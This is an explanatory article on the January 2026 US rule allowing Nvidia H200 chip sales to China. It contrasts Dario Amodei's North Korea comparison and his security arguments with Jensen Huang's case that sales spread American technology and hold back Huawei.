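# Selling American AI chips to China: Dario Amodei's North Korea comparison and Jensen Huang's case for sales

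## The chips, the export rules and the decision of January 2026

In January 2026 the United States government created a legal way for Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to buyers in China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told an audience in Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). In December of that year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the United States does best when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

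### What the chips do and who can make them

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia first sold for computer games. To draw a picture, a chip has to work out the color of millions of dots, and it can work on many of them at the same time. Neural networks, the software behind today's AI, turned out to suit the same hardware. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize objects in photographs. After that success Nvidia turned its investments toward AI, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts.

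A neural network is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, a developer repeatedly feeds it data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers, which a GPU can split among thousands of small calculating units. A single chip would take far too long to train a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, and could not hold all of it in memory, so developers wire many thousands of chips together.

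Running a finished model, or inference, takes far less calculation per request than training, but requests keep coming. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory and calculate with them again. The link between processor and memory can therefore matter as much as calculating speed, and the January rule limits both. According to NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026), inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload, partly because newer models write many "thinking" tokens before they answer.

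Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running models. It depends on the number and speed of the chips and how well their owner uses them. A country with slower chips can make up some of the difference with more chips, if it can get them.

AI chips are hard to get because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce the silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Each chip contains billions of transistors, and making them requires some of the world's most sophisticated equipment. ABC News reported in December 2026 that factories, packaging plants and memory makers were all struggling to keep up with demand. Making an H200 for a Chinese buyer may therefore use factory capacity that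 an American buyer wanted, and part of the January rule addresses this.

Chips are one layer of what the industry calls the technology stack, the layers on which AI runs. Huang likes to describe it as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, then chips and systems, infrastructure, models, and applications on top. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Moving code written for CUDA to another maker's chips takes work, which gives customers a reason to stay with Nvidia.

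### The controls of 2022 and the chips that fit under them

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a product to certain countries or buyers without a government license. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. Under a "presumption of denial", its officials reject a license application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. The January 2026 decision replaced the first policy with the second.

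Controls on AI chips for China began in August 2022, when President Joe Biden's administration restricted exports of Nvidia's two strongest data-center chips, the A100 and the H100. Broader rules followed in October. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes the aim as keeping advanced processing power from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. The limits were based on performance, so Nvidia could design chips that stayed within them. It produced the A800 and the H800, versions of the two restricted chips with slower connections between chips, and sold them to China.

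In October 2023 the administration tightened the thresholds, which then covered the A800 and H800 too. The new rules also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese firm could not simply have the chips sent to a subsidiary abroad. Nvidia then designed the H20, cutting its calculating speed well below the new limits but keeping its memory fast. This made the chip weak for training but useful for inference. The government did not treat this as evasion, and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of this grade to China while the best ones stayed with the United States and its allies.

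Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion framework, which would have required licenses for Nvidia's data-center chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, but the older restrictions on China stayed in force.

### The H20, stopped and restarted

By then the new administration had already gone further than its predecessor by telling Nvidia, on April 9, 2025, that exporting the H20 to China now required a license. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its connections to other chips, neither of which the earlier thresholds had limited. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before the requirement, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for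 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

The halt lasted about three months. In July 2025, after Huang lobbied intensely, including in meetings at the White House and in Beijing, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Nvidia's rival AMD won the same clearance for a comparable chip, the MI308. The first licenses came in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, an unusual condition, but they never published a regulation requiring it.

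China then told its companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia's revenue from the chip under the new licenses came to about $60 million, little more than 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter of the halt. Since then, any sale has needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments.

Some White House officials thought the failure helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which no longer had to compete with the H20. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that these officials reconsidered and chose a stronger chip, the H200, hoping Beijing would find it too good to refuse. The H200 was far more powerful than the H20 but older than Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which still could not be sold to China.

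Trump announced the change on social media on December 8, 2025, weeks after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and 25% would go to the United States. Trump said he had told Xi, who had responded "positively!", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025). eeNews Europe reported that similar terms could apply to AMD and Intel, while Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, would remain restricted.

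### The rule of January 2026

A social media post does not change a regulation, so the Bureau of Industry and Security formally made the change on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets more detailed conditions than most accounts of the decision suggest.

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance, or TPP, below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform in a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published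 the rule. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and weaker chips can qualify too.

BIS and the other reviewing agencies consider applications that pass those tests case by case, and can still refuse them. Applications without the required certifications still face a presumption of denial. The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial for shipments that start in another country and for Chinese companies' data centers outside China and Macau.

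The seller must then certify that the exports will not delay existing or new orders from customers in the United States for any of the seller's advanced chips, not just the model going to China. It must also certify that the orders for China will not take up factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

The rule also caps volume. BIS writes in the introduction that China and Macau together may receive no more than 50% of the quantity of a product that has gone to customers for use in the United States. The binding text uses total TPP instead of units, measured from the chip's first commercial shipments in the United States up to the date of the application. For a single model, the two versions are equivalent because every unit has the same TPP. The cap rules out a repeat of the H20, because a chip that Nvidia designed for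 China and sold nowhere else would have no American sales and therefore a quota of zero.

Every shipment must also pass through an independent testing laboratory before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and hold no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may test a sample that it picks from each batch. It must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes and no better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to check only technical capabilities such as processing speed, memory and connections between chips.

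The remaining conditions concern who will use the chips. The seller must confirm that they are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The conditions also cover remote access, because a customer can use a chip over the internet without owning it. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and North Korea. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass a model trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. It also must not let a barred party use such a model remotely.

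These user conditions are harder to check than the technical ones. A laboratory in the United States can measure a chip's speed, but the seller relies mainly on the buyer to learn who logs in to a data center in China a year later, and BIS relies mainly on the seller. BIS promises routine checks by "any methods it deems appropriate" but doesn't name the methods.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, justified the change by saying that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", an argument close to Huang's own.

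### How the government collects the 25%

Trump had spoken of 25% being "paid to the United States of America", and press accounts often describe the charge as a cut of Nvidia's revenue. Legally, it is a tariff on imports, which can apply to chips sold to China because they enter the United States first.

The H200 is made outside the United States. Under the January rule, it must enter the country for testing before it can go to China, and a duty of 25% of its value applies on entry. Trump imposed the duty on January 14, the day after BIS announced the rule and the day before it took effect, in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.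 The stated threat is dependence on foreign factories, because the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires.

The exemptions show that the duty is aimed mainly at chips that are imported into the United States and then exported again. Chips for American data centers are exempt, as are chips for repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry or public bodies in the United States. American customs law often lets importers reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules it out here. Otherwise Nvidia might have been able to reclaim the duty as soon as the chips left for China.

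The duty also applies only to chips within two small ranges of processing performance and memory bandwidth, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. The analysis infers that the targets are the H200 and the MI325X, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the same two chips as examples. A weaker chip outside both ranges could get a license under the BIS rule and owe nothing under this tariff.

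The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour. A duty on entry raises the same money, and presidents have used such duties many times. It also gives the 25% a firmer basis than the 15% of the previous August, which rested on officials' stated expectations. The importer has to pay the duty, and NVIDIA has warned shareholders that it may be unable to pass all or any of the cost on to Chinese customers.

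### Amodei, Huang and their companies

Huang moved to the United States at the age of nine, studied electrical engineering, and designed microprocessors at AMD before founding Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem. He has been its chief executive since then, except for a brief gap in 2026. He resigned that year, and on November 23 Nvidia announced that its board had unanimously reinstated him, while an investigation continued into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia's revenue was $216 billion in its fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July, including $89.0 billion from data centers.

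Amodei trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models. It rents very large numbers of chips but does not sell any, and it competes with Chinese developers who would also like to rent them on that scale.

Huang and Amodei each argue for a policy that would suit their own company. Chinese orders would bring Nvidia revenue and keep developers on its software, and a shortage of chips in China would hold back some of Anthropic's rivals. These interests are a reason to check both men's claims, but they do not show that either man is wrong or insincere.

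Their companies are also business partners. In November 2025, two months before the Davos speech, Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025). Nvidia's share was up to $10 billion, according to Bowden's *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where Claude would run on Nvidia hardware. The H200 decision that Amodei attacked stood to benefit one of his own company's suppliers and prospective investors.

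Amodei made the comparison on stage in Davos on January 20, 2026, five days after the BIS rule took effect. Huang has argued for sales before other audiences, and the two did not debate the question face to face.

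## Amodei's argument: how chip sales could become state power

Amodei made the North Korea comparison at least three times within a week, and his target changed slightly each time.

### Three versions of the comparison

The best-known version of Amodei's argument comes from his January 20 interview at Davos with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he called shipping the chips "a big mistake" and "crazy" before he brought up North Korea. PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* quotes him at greater length, including the phrase "and, you know, bragging", which referred to boasting about who made the casings. TechRadar also reported the detail about the casings. To explain his objection, Amodei described AI models as "essentially cognition" and asked the audience to imagine as many as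 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, all "under the control of ...".

At the same Davos meeting, Amodei shared a panel called "The Day After AGI" with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked him about the administration's idea that selling chips would bind China into American supply chains. According to the World Economic Forum's speech-recognition transcript, Amodei first suggested that this reasoning might make sense for a technology like telecoms. He then asked whether America would sell nuclear weapons to North Korea "because that produces some profit for Boeing", and imagined someone pointing to Boeing's casings and concluding that "The US is winning."

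Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported that Amodei published the essay, which is about the risks of AI, on Monday, January 26. In the essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei disputes the claim that "spreading our tech stack around the world" lets America win "some general, unspecified economic battle". He likens this to selling weapons to North Korea and "then bragging that the missile casings are made by ...", though he does not mention Boeing's profit in this passage.

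The panel answer mentions both profit and boasting, so only the emphasis changes. The change still matters because profit is a motive, and supporters of chip sales can say it isn't theirs. Huang makes a strategic argument, that the United States gains influence when other countries build on its technology. Amodei answers that a supplier's share in a product matters little if the product lets the buyer overpower the supplier. This is true of nuclear weapons, but whether it is true of AI chips depends on the rest of his argument.

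In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei supported his case by citing the heads of Chinese AI companies, whom he quoted as saying, "It's the embargo on chips that's holding us back," according to SiliconANGLE. Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* misreported this, saying that he "questioned claims by chip industry leaders" that export restrictions were holding them back. The error matters because complaints from Chinese AI developers are some evidence that the controls are slowing them down, while complaints from American chipmakers reflect their lost sales.

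### The argument step by step

The essay is about "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work by itself for days or weeks on a task. The chips that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Chips affect both how capable the model becomes and how many copies its owner can run.

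Amodei does not set out his case against chip sales as a list, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Chips and the machines that make them are the tightest bottleneck on building powerful AI.
2. China is several years behind the United States in its ability to produce frontier chips in quantity.
3. Powerful AI is very likely to arrive within those years.
4. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the country that leads at that point may be able to pull further ahead.
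5. A government that controls powerful AI, and faces no equal, could gain decisive powers of surveillance and military force.
6. Selling chips to China now therefore helps its government at the worst possible time.

Amodei's argument depends most on the claim that a lead can reinforce itself. In a footnote, he accepts that the United States can deny China chips for a few years at most, because "on longer timescales, they will build their own chips." Unless something that happens in those few years has lasting effects, export controls would only postpone the outcome he fears.

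### Are chips really the bottleneck?

Amodei had developed much of this argument a year earlier, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that nearly matched the best American ones on some tasks at a much lower reported cost. The release seemed to show that clever engineering could replace chips and that the export controls had failed.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied in January 2025 that more efficient training speeds up every developer's progress without reducing demand for chips. Models improve smoothly as developers put more compute into training, a pattern AI researchers call scaling laws. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Developers then spend the same amount or more on a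 better model, because a better model is worth so much to them.

Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, so somebody was due to produce a model as cheap as DeepSeek's. He estimated that DeepSeek's model roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, perhaps a half or a third of what a major American developer had. On these figures, its results were little evidence of what a talented team could do without many chips.

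In the same essay, Amodei argued that export controls should keep China from getting millions of chips, the number he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He never expected the controls to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. By this standard, the H200 decision matters to the extent that it moves China from tens of thousands of chips toward millions.

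Another objection is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to invent better methods. Anthropic answers in *2028* (May 2026) that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take chips. But it admits that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier, partly by smuggling chips and using data centers abroad. Another way to keep up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. A company that can copy discoveries needs less compute than one that has to make them. Anthropic replies that distillation also takes a minimum amount of compute, which is surely right, but that minimum may be much less than millions of chips.

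### The race between Chinese chips and powerful AI

Amodei's claim that America is "many years ahead" refers to making chips. Hassabis said in Davos that China's AI technology was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Both statements can be true because Chinese developers have been training their models partly on American chips.

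Nvidia objects that every chip it cannot sell in China becomes demand for Huawei. Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, raised this with Amodei in early 2025. Over 10 to 15 years, Amodei replied, "that's probably correct — they probably will catch up." But he thought this would be too late to matter, because the years that counted were 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. He said a decade was "like an eternity" by comparison.

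In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Amodei adds that America cannot get China "addicted" to its chips, because China is determined to develop its own industry "one way or another", and that selling it chips in the meantime only gives it a boost. Anthropic notes in its paper that Beijing's big semiconductor programs began years before the export controls. This is good evidence of China's determination, but the controls could still affect how fast its industry develops. Huawei may well improve sooner if Chinese customers have no other supplier. Amodei's better reply is that Huawei will not improve soon enough.

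That reply depends on his forecast being right. In January 2025 he thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A year later he wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away, with "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes a world in 2028, when the company expects powerful AI to have arrived. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, mocks this sequence in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, writing that such AI is "always two years away from being two years away."

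Amodei's forecast has slipped less than the joke implies. AI that arrives in 2027 will also "have arrived" by 2028, and Amodei had already allowed for 2030 when he spoke to Schneider. AI also continued to progress after Ding wrote. By September 2026, Amodei was worried, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that it had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer.

Ding's more serious objection is that inventing a technology is different from putting it to use. He has studied how more than ten general-purpose technologies spread, and found that each took a long time. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, denying China chips for a few years achieves less. The long-run drawback of the controls, a Chinese chip industry that Washington can no longer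 influence, also matters more.

Anthropic claims in its paper that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding traces this claim to a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine, and thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. Amodei concedes in the essay that many of AI's effects on society may come a few years after the technology.

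Amodei writes that he would oppose sales even if powerful AI were much further away. On that timeline, he could no longer argue that sales help China at the worst time, because China would have its own chips before the critical moment. His remaining argument is that America gets nothing worthwhile in return, because China will never become dependent on American chips. Huang disagrees, so on a long timeline the whole dispute is about whether selling chips creates dependence.

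### A lead that feeds itself

In this loop, developers use an AI model to write code and do research, which helps them finish a better model sooner. The better model then speeds up work on its successor. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that this had already begun at Anthropic, and that models might be only one to two years from building the next generation by themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations has since reported that models generate 80% of Anthropic's code. The company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years before. However, code is only one of the things that go into a better model.

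A loop of this kind lengthens the leader's head start only if the leader improves faster than its rival. If two countries improve their AI at the same percentage rate and one starts a year earlier, the other will reach every level exactly a year later. A country with more chips can improve faster because it can run more experiments and put more AI researchers to work. If China had as many chips as the United States, the American head start would not grow. A constant lag could still be dangerous if AI came to change enough in a year.

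On the Davos panel, Hassabis was less sure that the loop would close. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he says it could work for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly. In natural science, someone may have to test the answer in a laboratory, and robotics involves hardware that cannot be hurried. Amodei agreed in part, saying that AI cannot speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and model training time, but he still expected the loop as a whole to go faster than people imagine.

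Another difficulty is that Chinese spies could copy the leading model, and America would immediately lose much of its advantage. Amodei told Schneider that keeping models safe from theft by a state for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from the US government and from the models themselves. He added that running a stolen model is fairly easy, but using it to develop the next one is much harder. A thief would also need chips to run the stolen model on a large scale.

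Amodei has not been consistent about how long a lead could last. In the January 2025 essay, he raised the possibility that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Soon afterwards, in the interview with Schneider, he said that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". He sounded closer to the second view in early 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the other side is always catching up."

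Amodei defended a more modest claim to Patel. He argued that AI will at some point give whoever has it a large advantage in national security, for example by letting them break into any computer system that lacks an equivalent defense. He said governments will then have to negotiate, openly or not, over what he called the rules of the road. He wants democracies to have the stronger bargaining position when they do.

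Patel was doubtful. Three years earlier he had expected a decisive moment within two or three years, but AI had instead kept improving and spreading. Amodei said he did not know whether there would be one such moment, several, or a longer window. This version of his argument is easier to believe than one based on a runaway lead, and it does not require America to stay ahead forever. But the benefit is also smaller. America would have a stronger position in a future negotiation, which is worth having, though nobody can yet say how much difference it would make.

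### What a government could do with powerful AI

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Amodei thinks powerful AI could remove this limit on their power. He describes swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, and surveillance systems that could read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. AI could also tailor propaganda to each person over months or years, or advise a ruler on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck". He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.

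Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter an attacker with powerful AI. The AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also rely on surveillance and propaganda, so that there was never a clear moment to retaliate. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to count on that.

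Another reply is that defenses will improve along with attacks. Amodei says only comparably powerful AI could provide those defenses, so it still matters who has such AI.

Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China shouldn't both have powerful AI and keep each other in check. Amodei answered that nuclear deterrence is stable because both sides know what a war would do to them. With AI, each side might believe it had a 90% chance of winning and decide to fight, even though they couldn't both be right.

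Even a stable balance would leave the Chinese government free to use AI against its own people, regardless of which country is ahead. But as Patel pointed out, this weakens the case for chip controls, because a government like North Korea's might stay in power with much worse AI than everyone else's. If repression takes only modest AI, China may already have enough chips for it. Amodei did not really rebut this, and instead talked about what democracies could safely share and his hope that AI might eventually help citizens protect themselves from surveillance.

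Amodei wrote in 2025 that even if China only matched the United States in AI, it could probably direct more talent and money to military uses. In ChinAI, Ding doubts that China would make good use of equal AI, because it is often slow to adopt what it invents. Its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, despite giants such as Alibaba, and its armed forces lag well behind America's in sharing technology and facilities with industry. This evidence comes from past technologies under ordinary conditions. It makes a Chinese military breakthrough less likely, but has little bearing on police surveillance, where China has adopted technology quickly.

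A 404 Media writer objected to the framework of the 2025 essay, in which either America leads alone or the two countries compete as equals. The writer preferred an American "AI dystopia" to a Chinese one but did not see why those should be the only choices. Amodei partly addresses this objection in the later essay, where he lists democracies as the next greatest danger after the Chinese Communist Party and says he wants a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda.

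Withholding chips would also hurt ordinary Chinese people, and Americans who would gain from trade. Patel reminded Amodei that engagement with China since the 1970s had made a billion people much better off without making the country democratic. Amodei replied that powerful AI will make growth easy and leave political freedom as the hard part. He would sell China the medicines that AI discovers but not the data centers. He had earlier suggested to Schneider that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for drug research or energy production and block requests about weapons. China would then receive many of the benefits, but American companies would decide which ones, and Beijing is unlikely to be content with that.

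### Buying time for safety

Amodei's second reason for withholding chips concerns the AI that American companies are building more than it concerns China. He thinks developers do not yet know how to control such systems reliably and need more time to learn.

He explained this most clearly on the panel with Hassabis, who expected human-level AI to take perhaps five to ten years. Amodei said he preferred that timeline to his own. "Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He said that if America stopped selling chips, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was confident they could work that out.

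The January essay calls the same idea a "buffer" that democracies can use to build AI more carefully. Amodei had told Schneider, for example, that if America is two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead on safety and still be eighteen months ahead. American companies can slow down together because a single law can bind them all, but no such law covers both the United States and China.

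This purpose requires only a temporary lead, so it still applies even if the self-reinforcing loop turns out to be weak. But nothing obliges anyone to use the extra time for safety. American companies also race each other, and they could use a longer lead over China to pursue profits or faster development instead. Amodei is aware of this problem, and complains in the essay that policymakers have largely rejected even simple measures because there is so much money in AI. Export controls could give American companies time to be cautious, but only regulation or an agreement among the companies would make them use it that way.

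Ding questions whether a big lead is safer. In ChinAI, he cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues of teams racing to build AI. In that model, if the teams keep their progress private, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability and safer at high ones. Ding also argues that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Anthropic, by contrast, says Beijing is more likely to engage when America has a large lead.

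In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and again asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). We would expect that reaction if Ding's objection is right, but Beijing might have rejected an American slowdown plan even if it hadn't mentioned chips.

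## Huang's argument: how chip sales could become American influence

Huang also spoke in Davos that week. On January 21, 2026, the day after Amodei's interview with Bloomberg, he talked for half an hour with Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock. In the full transcript, Digital Watch's *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA* (2026), neither man mentions China or chip sales to it. Huang came closest when he called the release of DeepSeek's open model "a huge event" for companies around the world, but he didn't say that DeepSeek is Chinese. He also praised Anthropic's Claude, which he said Nvidia used throughout the company.

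Huang has argued for selling to China on other occasions, most fully in April 2026, when Patel questioned him about it for more than half an hour in *Jensen Huang*, an episode of Patel's podcast. The Davos talk is still useful because it explains the view of the industry on which Huang bases his argument.

### AI as a country's infrastructure

In Davos, Huang used his five-layer cake to argue that people think too much about models. Models are only the fourth layer, and he expects the economic benefit to come from the applications above them, in fields such as health care and manufacturing. He told Fink that every country should have AI as part of its infrastructure, like electricity and roads. A country could start with an open model, which anyone can download and modify, and develop it with its own language and culture.

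A country that took this advice would control its own models, but in most cases it would still have to import the chips. Nvidia would gain customers, and the United States would supply the chips that other countries' AI runs on. This is roughly what Huang means when he talks about the world building on "the American tech stack".

Huang also uses the five layers to object to export controls. He asked Patel why one layer of the industry should "lose an entire market" so that another could benefit, and complained that the policy served a single company. But Amodei is mainly concerned with who has the most capable models, and his case is about danger to the country. A loss of chip sales could be worth accepting if that danger is large, so Huang's objection is persuasive only to someone who already thinks it is small.

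### The case for sales in five premises

Huang's remarks to investors, interviewers and Congress fit together like this:

1. Developers write software for the platform that most people already use.
2. About half of the world's AI developers are in China.
3. What they build on American chips, including the models they give away, will run best on American chips everywhere else.
4. Sales in China bring American chipmakers money and scale, which pay for research and help them stay ahead.
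5. A ban gives Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor, where it can grow until it is ready to export.

He concludes that export controls cost America influence around the world and do little to keep AI out of China's hands.

Programmers want their software to run on as many machines as possible, so a platform with many users attracts more software, which in turn attracts more users. Huang told Patel that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs were in use, in every major cloud service and in everything from single graphics cards to supercomputers. He called this installed base the single most important thing a developer wants.

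His figures for China are looser. In October 2025 he said that about half the world's AI researchers were there, according to Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*. He told Patel that China had half the researchers and, later in the interview, half the developers. These are different groups, since researchers invent methods and developers build products with them. He gave no source for either figure. His argument doesn't depend on the exact share, though, because even a quarter of the world's developers would be a lot to lose.

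Those developers could affect other countries through their open models. Huang says China contributes more open models than anyone else and has built them on Nvidia's platform. If Chinese developers switched to Huawei, a company in India or Kenya that downloaded their latest model might find that it ran best on Huawei's chips. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model "on Huawei first". He fears a split between open models that run on foreign hardware and closed ones that run on American hardware.

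Patel objected that an open model can run on any maker's chips. Huang replied, "Suppose it doesn't," and asked him to imagine one that its developers had optimized for Huawei. The disagreement is partly about degree, since a model can run on many kinds of chip and still be much cheaper to run on one of them.

### How much money is at stake

On an earnings call in 2025, Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and said it was "effectively closed" to American companies, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang gives no period for the figure in the quoted remark. If he meant one year's sales, it equals almost a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2026. The estimate covers the whole market, but Nvidia could once have expected most of it, because Huang says the company had 95% of the Chinese market before its share fell to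 zero.

This is a great deal of money, but Nvidia doesn't need it to pay for research. In October 2025, as Ma reported, Huang said that all Nvidia's financial forecasts assumed no sales in China, and that any sales there would be "a bonus". He also told Patel that Nvidia had a shortage of GPUs. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips that China would have bought, so a ban costs it less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Huang's claim that any extra sale helps the American technology industry is true, but it adds little to his case and matters less than the effect on Huawei.

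### What a ban could do for Huawei

"Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," Huang said on the same earnings call. Designing a chip and writing its software costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a million. Sales in China let Huawei spread that cost over more chips. Its customers also find faults and write programs that make the chips more useful to later buyers. Chinese developers who could have chosen Nvidia might never have done this work for Huawei.

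By May 2026, Huang thought this was already happening. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he said that Huawei had had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence", and was now competing with American companies in other countries. A record year is consistent with his theory, but Huawei might have grown quickly anyway as demand for AI rose.

Patel asked why a foreign buyer would want Huawei's chips when export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, leaving Huawei with a much older manufacturing process than Nvidia's. Huang answered that manufacturing matters less than people think. He said that from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to the Blackwell generation that followed, transistors improved by about 75% but performance rose 50-fold. Most of the gain came from the design of the whole system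 and its software. Huawei could try to make up for its older manufacturing in the same way, but Nvidia achieved the 50-fold gain and will keep improving its designs while Huawei catches up.

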